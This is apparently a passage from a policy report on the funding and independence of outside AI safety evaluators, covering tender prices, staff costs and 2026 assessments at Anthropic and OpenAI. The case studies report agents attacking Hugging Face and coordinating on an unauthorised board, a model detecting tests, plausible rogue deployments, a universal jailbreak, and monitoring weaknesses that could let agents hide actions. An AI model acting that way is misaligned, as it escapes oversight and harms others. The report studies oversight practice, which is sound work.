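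Most of these problems would exist even if every evaluator had many customers. The guidance is more relevant to the quality of evaluations than to their independence, because an evaluator that followed it might produce clearer and more reliable results but could still depend on one developer for its next contract.

On questions of independence, each group's answers matter more than the total. Suppose a survey of 121 people treats 75% agreement as consensus, and all 30 evaluators in it reject a proposal that developers should approve reports before publication. If the other 91 participants accept it, the proposal passes with 75.2% agreement, even though the evaluators would have to work under it. Developers could be outvoted in the same way on a rule they considered unsafe.

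The second round can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Some participants change their answers because they have learned something from the others, and some because they don't want to delay a compromise. Participants can also support a principle in a survey without having to act on it. A developer and an evaluator might agree that outside findings should be published promptly and still disagree about a particular draft a week before launch.

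## Prices and budgets: tenders, government testing and staff costs

Developers and evaluators rarely publish prices, and OpenAI's contract excerpts don't include them. Governments have to announce many of the contracts they award, and their notices show what public bodies pay outsiders to write tests, run them and give advice. These prices are only a rough guide to developers' fees, because developers usually buy a quick test of one unreleased model, which governments seldom do.

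### The European Commission's tender

In 2025 the European Commission asked for bids on technical assistance with AI safety, split into six lots that different suppliers could win. The total was at first €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the value of each lot. The largest was €2 million for work on cyberattacks. The lots on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks were worth €1.8 million each. Those on harmful manipulation and on social risks such as discrimination were worth €1.2 million each, and software to test AI agents got €1.08 million. By July the total had risen to €9,330,000, according to the Commission's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025),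 so some lots may be worth slightly more.

The CBRN lot went to the FAR.AI consortium that includes SecureBio. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names one more partner, SaferAI, and three subcontractors: GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The work lasts three years, so €1.8 million comes to €50,000 a month for six organisations. If each of them assigned one full-time person, the contract would pay for 18 person-years:

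€1,800,000 / (6 × 3) = €100,000 per person-year

That sum has to cover salaries, overheads and computing. It is modest for people who could work at a frontier developer, though the real figure depends on how many staff the partners use.

The price of a single evaluation is harder to work out because each of the five risk lots combines several services. The European Commission wants workshops on how harm could occur, new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapted versions of existing public tests, a standard way to report results, and regular briefings. Suppliers must also provide red-teaming and uplift studies on demand. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without an AI model's help. Because the Commission pays for the private tests under a contract, evaluators avoid the hold-up problem even though no other customer can use those tests.

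The social-risk work went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had earlier helped the Commission's AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office pays METR for advice, but METR doesn't say how much. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, so the tender supports fewer separate organisations than might be expected from six lots.

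### Contracts with the British government

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts. In July 2025, DSIT awarded one of the largest to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous AI. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, without explaining the difference.

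DSIT received 18 bids for this contract, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. With that many bidders, it could have pushed hard for a low price, but it gave price only 20% of the marks, compared with 70% for quality and 10% for social value. Under a common scoring formula, the cheapest bid would get all 20 points for price, and a bid 25% more expensive would get 16. The more expensive bidder could make up the difference by scoring four more of the 70 points for quality. A government that wants a reliable supply of evaluators has some reason not to push prices down.

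The number of bids also suggests that many organisations can help build tests. Far fewer may be able to examine an unreleased frontier model at short notice, so this contract is weak evidence of how scarce evaluators are for the developers who hire them.

Some of the money goes through intermediaries. In October 2024, UK AISI set up a fund to buy dangerous-capability tests from outsiders because it wanted to "massively increase" its collection. DSIT paid the company Smarter Society £2.3 million under a contract of just over five months to administer the fund. Most of that presumably went to the people who wrote the tests, but the contract notice doesn't list them or their prices. DSIT published the notice almost a year after awarding the contract (DSIT, 2025).

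### What a study costs

Two other contracts give a better idea of the cost per evaluation. Under *Human Uplift Studies*, DSIT paid Imperial College Projects £210,280.96 for one laboratory trial. DSIT wanted to measure how far language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. The supplier had to randomly assign people with different levels of biology training to groups and have them carry out a laboratory task.

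The second contract pays Prolific, which recruits people for online research, to find participants for UK AISI's own studies. Its value is £5 million. AISI expected about 20 uplift studies and between 20 and 40 studies of AI's effects on people, or 40 to 60 in all:

£5,000,000 / 60 = £83,000 per study

£5,000,000 / 40 = £125,000 per study

These averages could be much too high. Each uplift study needs about 200 participants for four hours, so 20 studies would take 16,000 hours. At an illustrative £15 an hour, participants would earn £240,000 in total. Experts would cost more, and one of the other studies could involve up to 25,000 people, but ordinary studies seem unlikely to use up £5 million. According to AISI's *AI Security Institute: Human Participant Recruitment and Platform Support*, the procurement set up a framework agreement, in which a buyer fixes the terms and then places orders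 as needed. The £5 million is therefore probably a ceiling.

The Prolific contract also excludes much of the work, because UK AISI's staff have to design the studies and analyse the results. Imperial had to develop and run its trial, with UK AISI's close involvement, so £210,000 is probably closer to the full price of a careful human study, although this is only one contract, from 2024.

### Comparing contracts by month

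Several contracts have a stated length, so we can compare their monthly cost. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) records a payment to Faculty for improving UK AISI's understanding of how people might attack a model's safeguards. DSIT (2026) hired RAND Europe, a research institute, to develop ways to monitor the risks of using advanced AI in critical infrastructure. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids for a year's work on chemistry and biology tests, which included helping AISI check that its automatic graders scored answers properly.

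| Supplier | Work | Value | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Threats to safeguards | £298,630 | 4.5 months | £66,000 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | 6 months | £58,000 |
| Open to bids | Chemistry and biology tests | £950,000 (estimate) | 1 year | £79,000 |
| FAR.AI and five others | CBRN tests and advice for the Commission | €1.8 million | 3 years | €50,000 |

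DSIT paid Faculty more per month than the Commission planned to pay six organisations together. Short projects often cost more per month because the supplier has to find staff quickly and then move them to other work. Faculty may also have used a bigger team. If four people worked full-time on its contract, they supplied 1.5 person-years at about £199,000 per person-year. Four people at RAND Europe would have supplied two person-years at about £174,000 per person-year. With eight people, the cost per person-year would be half as much in both cases.

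One much larger contract is only partly about frontier AI. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, is to receive £10.5 million before tax to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes the centre's purpose as helping others create new tests and evaluation tools, and its research programme focuses on highly capable systems. According to DSIT, the contract runs for four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. That money could make testing cheaper for everyone, but it doesn't cover small evaluators' running costs.

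### Governments as testers, customers and funders

UK AISI does much of its testing itself. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot with three levels of testing. The lightest uses automated tests and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff move to the second level and spend another week or two on manual work, such as finding better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The most thorough level includes full red-teaming by experts and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

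The institute chose to focus on severe risks, especially where government has special expertise, such as national security, and where its work wouldn't duplicate that of others. It didn't think the science was mature enough for outside evaluators to certify a model as safe.

Besides hiring suppliers and supporting METR, UK AISI has run a bounty programme that offered individuals and organisations money for new tests of autonomous systems. AISI also wanted to license software that helps models do better on such tests. It got more interest than it expected and extended the deadline. A bounty lets a newcomer sell a test without first winning a developer's trust, but the seller may do unpaid work on an idea the institute rejects.

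UK AISI once paid for a review of itself. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) covers a £63,542.92 contract for SaferAI, a small organisation based in Paris, to review the institute's risk assessment methods. SaferAI was the only bidder, and DSIT said that competition was impossible for technical reasons. As with developers and their evaluators, the subject of the review paid the reviewer, and SaferAI could hope for more British contracts. SaferAI does have another public customer, though, because it belongs to the consortium working for the Commission.

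The Commission relies more on suppliers, though it has its own testing expertise. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, so they should be able to judge what they buy, which many government departments can't do with AI.

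In the United States, CAISI has also hired SecureBio, which doesn't give the award's value. SecureBio counts this award and the European contract as its two major government contracts for biological evaluations. They make SecureBio less dependent on developers, but losing either could still hurt it.

### The American agreement with Scale AI

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, agreed to develop new tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Scale AI would run the tests for any developer that wanted them, and the developer could decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects.

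According to Scale, this would spare governments the "costly and time-consuming" job of building their own testing facilities. A developer could also test a model once and share the results with the state institutes of ten countries instead of repeating similar tests for each. Scale stood to gain from the arrangement. It gave no prices in its announcement and promised developers more details within weeks, and it is unclear whether any of them used the service.

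In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale. Meta's rivals would then have had good reason not to share unreleased models with Scale. Government backing can bring customers to an evaluator, but there are so few developers that an investment by one can put off most of the others.

### Does free government testing replace paid work?

Developers may buy less from private evaluators if a government will test their models for free. In the bargaining formula, a free government test lowers an evaluator's price just as a good in-house alternative does. The effect should be greatest for work that both governments and private evaluators can do, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

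Government testing also creates work for outsiders. UK AISI pays them for many of the test questions, laboratory trials and study participants it needs. It gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so new evaluators don't have to write their own. A worrying result from a government test might also lead a developer to hire a specialist to investigate further.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both government and other outside testing in April 2026. UK AISI examined the model's hacking abilities and safeguards, SecureBio tested it on biology, and OpenAI ran its own campaigns with outside red-teamers. Free government testing didn't eliminate other outside work, but OpenAI might have bought more without it. To measure displacement, we would need to know what developers bought before and after a state institute began offering a particular test.

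Governments may change which evaluators get paid more than they change the total spent. An evaluator that loses a short red-teaming job to UK AISI can't necessarily win a three-year contract to write tests for the Commission, which requires a formal bid, a longer commitment and usually partners. One way for small groups to take part is to share a tender lot, as FAR.AI did with five other organisations.

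### GPT-5.5 and the limits of a government test

Public money doesn't guarantee access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI rated it the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test that version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

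The repair may well have been good, and OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts, so one jailbreak wouldn't necessarily have led to disaster. Still, money can't have been the main obstacle to checking the repair, since another six hours of expert work would have cost £6,000 even at £1,000 an hour. UK AISI needed enough time with the right version, and OpenAI had no obligation to provide that or to act on the findings.

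Access can also vary between governments. Transformer reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to American organisations and UK AISI, worrying central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere. Even CISA, the American cyber defence agency, reportedly lacked access. A well-funded state tester can therefore depend on developers for access, just as METR does. The Commission has a stronger legal position because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and ask developers to restrict them.

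### Evaluators' staff costs

Most of an evaluator's work requires skilled people whom frontier developers also want to hire. METR has said that its main constraint is finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that its ability to recruit them depends partly on fundraising because AI companies' pay has risen steeply. To judge a developer's safety arguments, METR needs staff who understand how the developer trains and protects its models, and many of those staff could work for that developer instead.

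The companies that buy safety tests also raise the cost of producing them. If staff account for 80% of a test's $100,000 cost, a 25% pay rise increases the cost to $120,000. With an evaluator's bargaining share of 0.3, the price rises by only $14,000, and the evaluator absorbs the other $6,000.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports what experts earn from AI training and evaluation tasks, using records from the recruitment platform micro1 for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The quarter with the most difficult tasks and rarest qualifications earned 35% to 50% more, while those with routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for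 the easiest.

A biologist who normally earns the equivalent of $100 an hour would get $135 to $150 an hour for the hardest work. The three biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio spent about 22 hours in total, which would cost about $3,300 at $150 an hour. Their time with the model is probably a small part of the expense, because someone also has to write and check the questions, build the software, negotiate access and write the report.

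These figures come from freelance work on one platform, and much of that work helps train models rather than test them. The figures don't show what METR or SecureBio pays permanent staff, but they suggest that routine evaluation may stay cheap while specialist work gets more expensive.

Tests also need replacing, because a question no longer distinguishes between the best models once they can all answer it. The replacement has to be harder, and Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last because fewer experts can write such questions. An evaluator that charged only for running an existing test would have no money to replace it. Publishing the questions makes tests go out of date faster, since developers may train on them, which is a good argument for the Commission's private tests.

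A rough estimate of the staff cost of one evaluation is possible. Suppose five people work for three weeks at £174,000 per person-year, the RAND Europe figure for a team of four:

5 × 3/52 × £174,000 = £50,000

A fee of £50,000 would cover a standard assessment of one model but not the months spent developing the tests. An evaluator that received this fee might appear to break even while relying on a donor to fund the development.

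### Computing costs

Models can be expensive to use in large tests. In April 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. At those prices, an attempt at a hacking challenge that used 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $13.50. Giving the model ten attempts at each of 226 challenges, the number Irregular used on GPT-6 Astra, would cost about $30,500. Using several agents at once or a more expensive model could easily raise that above $100,000. Free tokens can therefore be worth as much to an evaluator as several people's work on a test.

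Evaluators can save money by repeating tests only as often as they need to. If a model solves a task half the time, it takes 100 attempts to get the standard error of its success rate down to five percentage points, but only 36 if it succeeds 90% of the time. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the results are precise or stable enough. These savings help small evaluators most when they pay for their own computing, but they also reduce how much evaluators have to ask of developers.

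### Can these prices test the theory?

Public contracts can't confirm the low prices that monopsony theory predicts, because they show only what governments pay, and governments may value a test for different reasons than developers do. Prices may also reflect how difficult the work was or how large a team the supplier had to hire.

A better test would compare what an evaluator charges different customers for the same staff's time. Suppose a cybersecurity company charges banks £2,000 a day and an AI developer £1,400, a 30% discount. The developer might be using its power as a buyer, or the company might accept less because it values early access to the model. If the same developer paid £1,800 a day for work on models already on sale, early access would probably explain about two thirds of the discount. The comparison would also need to include free tokens, which can be worth more than the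 difference in fees.

Researchers would also need to know what the test was worth to the developer. If the developer had chosen to do the same work in-house, the cost of that work would give a rough lower limit on that value. Losing bids would show whether other evaluators would have worked for less, and refusals would show when a fee was too low for any evaluator to accept.

Researchers could also test whether evaluators lack other customers by tracking fees when a large new customer arrives. If that customer bought only biology evaluations, and developers then had to pay more for biology but not for other subjects, evaluators probably had too few other customers before. This comparison would require several years of fees, broken down by subject, which developers and evaluators could give to researchers in confidence without revealing any evaluation results.

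## Cases from 2026: outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

UK AISI had enough money to check OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 but couldn't get the right version of the model. Access and publication also mattered more than fees in most of the year's other outside assessments. To compare these cases, we need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see, who controlled the report, and what resulted. The early cases were small pilots. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something much larger.

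### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it let Apollo Research test early versions of the model. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. In its preliminary tests, the model had often recognised that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo would have needed many more experiments to learn much, and there wasn't time for them.

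Anthropic chose Apollo as the evaluator, controlled its access, and disclosed Apollo's refusal in the model's system card. It is unclear whether Apollo was paid. The refusal kept Anthropic from citing a reassuring verdict that Apollo didn't think it could support, but it didn't stop the release.

Anthropic could also turn to another evaluator. In March, METR reviewed the company's own report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR judged Anthropic's reasoning instead of running Apollo's tests, but its review gave the company some outside scrutiny to point to. Apollo doesn't seem to have suffered much either. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists later assessments of Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least two other developers were still willing to work with it.

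### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Frontier developers use their own AI agents for much of their coding and research, and rely partly on monitoring systems to catch agents that misbehave. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

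An Anthropic employee had initiated the work, and METR, as usual, took no money from the developer. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. One could have made the system much less likely to check some of the agents' activity, and METR thought it would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only query the model from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

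METR published an account on 26 March, with sensitive details removed. The exercise covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, but it was cheap. At the £174,000 per person-year estimated earlier for RAND Europe's contract, three weeks of one person's time would cost about £10,000, and that money was probably much easier to get than permission to enter.

### A report on four developers at once

In May, METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asked whether the agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise, and the four developers agreed to take part.

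Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including unedited records of their reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

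METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information could be published, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but couldn't veto it, and METR made clear that it wasn't asking for their approval. Some of METR's earlier arrangements had required a company's approval, as OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts do, so METR gained a good deal of freedom.

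But any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and METR wouldn't tell the public. This could make the participants look safer than the industry. If four of eight companies in such an exercise received damaging private reports and two of those four left, the public report would cover six companies, and only a third of them would have done badly, rather than half. Readers couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

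METR also admits that it softened the report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It says its need for good relationships with companies influenced these judgments and the design of the exercise, though it stands by its conclusions. This is some of the clearest evidence that refusing fees doesn't free an evaluator from pressure. METR was unusually candid about these choices, and another evaluator might have made them without saying so.

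### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood, was on contract to METR.

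OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The team could therefore explain how the agents had behaved but couldn't judge whether OpenAI had handled the incident well.

The team was originally going to spend two days on site. After it pointed out problems with the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

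There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents often made mistakes or missed key details.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people spent six days on site, so the free access was worth about $22,000 for each of those 18 person-days. The analysis and writing surely took longer than that, but the access was probably still worth more than the researchers' time. An evaluator that refused both payment and free access would have struggled to do this investigation.

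OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and general terms of the work, but kept the right to redact any other confidential information. For example, the team's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

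OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their decisions. An evaluator with this worry may soften a report even if it doesn't care about being invited back itself.

Still, the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board it hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI released its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators hadn't seen that report in advance and didn't check its claims, so their work doesn't count as an audit of OpenAI's account.

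### A separate test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. Each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

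The evaluators found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and another might have let them get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. A new review would be needed to determine how good the monitoring is now.

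OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose any redactions. In that respect, these terms were worse than those for the Hugging Face investigation, although the same organisations carried out both at about the same time.

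OpenAI had a better reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of a live monitoring system might help someone defeat it. That justifies removing details, but it's much harder to justify not telling readers that something is missing.

### Two promises and a choice of evaluator

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended, according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow.

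Six days later, Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

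Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, an average of at least $200 million a year each. The European Commission's whole AI safety tender, by comparison, was worth €9.33 million. It isn't clear how much of the money will pay for evaluations of Anthropic, but even a tenth of it would make Anthropic a very large customer in this field.

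Anthropic told reporters that it was paying directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also talking to METR about METR doing parts of the work with its own funding.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is substantial. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, Accenture is training 30,000 consultants to help clients adopt Anthropic's model Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI days earlier.

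The evaluators' open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, appeared on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Accenture seems to fail the letter's condition against other significant business. Large consultancies have the staff and security to expand embedded assessment quickly, but many of them also want to sell AI tools. If developers followed the letter strictly, they would have to choose mostly from the few small organisations that already do this work.

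Anthropic's agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture will offer similar work to other AI developers. More evaluators at each developer would make an omission easier to notice. But if Accenture becomes the main evaluator for several developers, they will all depend on one company's judgment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

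Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence from Anthropic because of METR's ties to the company's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about payments from Anthropic, but it doesn't fully address concerns about investors or personal connections.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

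Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI hasn't publicly said what else the researchers did.

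The researchers give a very different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

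Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. Wang said remaining employees would learn from the dismissals that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. A company has to be able to act against employees who leak secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish details about them. The researchers can't prove OpenAI's motives.

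Either way, the dismissals could make outside evaluators' work harder. Evaluators often depend on employees to explain what data exists and what to ask for. If employees think they could lose their jobs for saying too much, and don't know how much is too much, they will probably say less, and evaluators won't know what they have missed.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to let its staff continue to talk openly with them. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

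### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI continued to work with METR, but agreed to narrower work than METR had wanted.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and on agreed terms of access. In October, METR proposed a much broader survey of how a developer's models might misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment of this run would be less extensive. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if METR and OpenAI agree on what it will cover.

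Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. According to thezvi, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release models, which could reveal more about OpenAI's conduct than another set of scores would.

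Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models and help fix training problems. Goodfire will publish some findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, so much of the work is closer to contract work than to independent checking. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the developer has a far larger financial interest than any fee could give it.

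Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in all, about 35 times the staff time that METR spent on its pilot at Anthropic. The team will examine whether models try to covertly undermine their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Specifically, it will test four claims:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
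- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, which didn't let the evaluators independently disclose redactions.

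A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's records. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

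This rule is sensible because an employee can misremember or repeat a rumour, and a public report shouldn't present that as fact. But the company under examination decides whether to confirm the information, so the rule works well only if Apollo also has enough access to check what people tell it.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may freely speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee would therefore have trouble raising a concern discreetly through Apollo, and after October's dismissals, few may want to try. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

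METR takes no money for its part of the work, but it is unclear what the other three receive.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots".

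The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the evaluators had to do this, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to the company, Apollo can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and evaluators have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. The evaluators will also receive source code, training data and unreleased models when their work requires it, which is far more access than most outsiders have had.

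The disagreement arises partly because the phrase "employee-like access" is vague. Few employees can see everything in a company, so employee-like access need not be unlimited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* more usefully compares evaluators to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. The terms fall short of that standard, since such employees can presumably message and speak to their colleagues without first asking management.

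They also cover too little. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, one of the main tasks in Amodei's proposal. Nathan Calvin, who also criticizes the narrow scope, still considers the projects a reasonable first step, which seems fair. The agreements would attract much less criticism if OpenAI had presented them as better pilots and Altman hadn't promised more.

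### The cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the evaluator | Payment | Access | Control of publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Anthropic | Unclear | Early versions of the model | Anthropic disclosed the refusal in its system card | No formal assessment; Anthropic released the model |
| METR at Anthropic (March) | Anthropic, after an employee proposed it | No money from Anthropic | Three weeks with part of the monitoring and security systems | METR published, with sensitive details removed | New weaknesses found |
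| Frontier Risk Report (May) | METR, with the consent of four developers | No money from developers | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential information | No developer veto, but redactions and silent exit | Small rogue deployments judged plausible |
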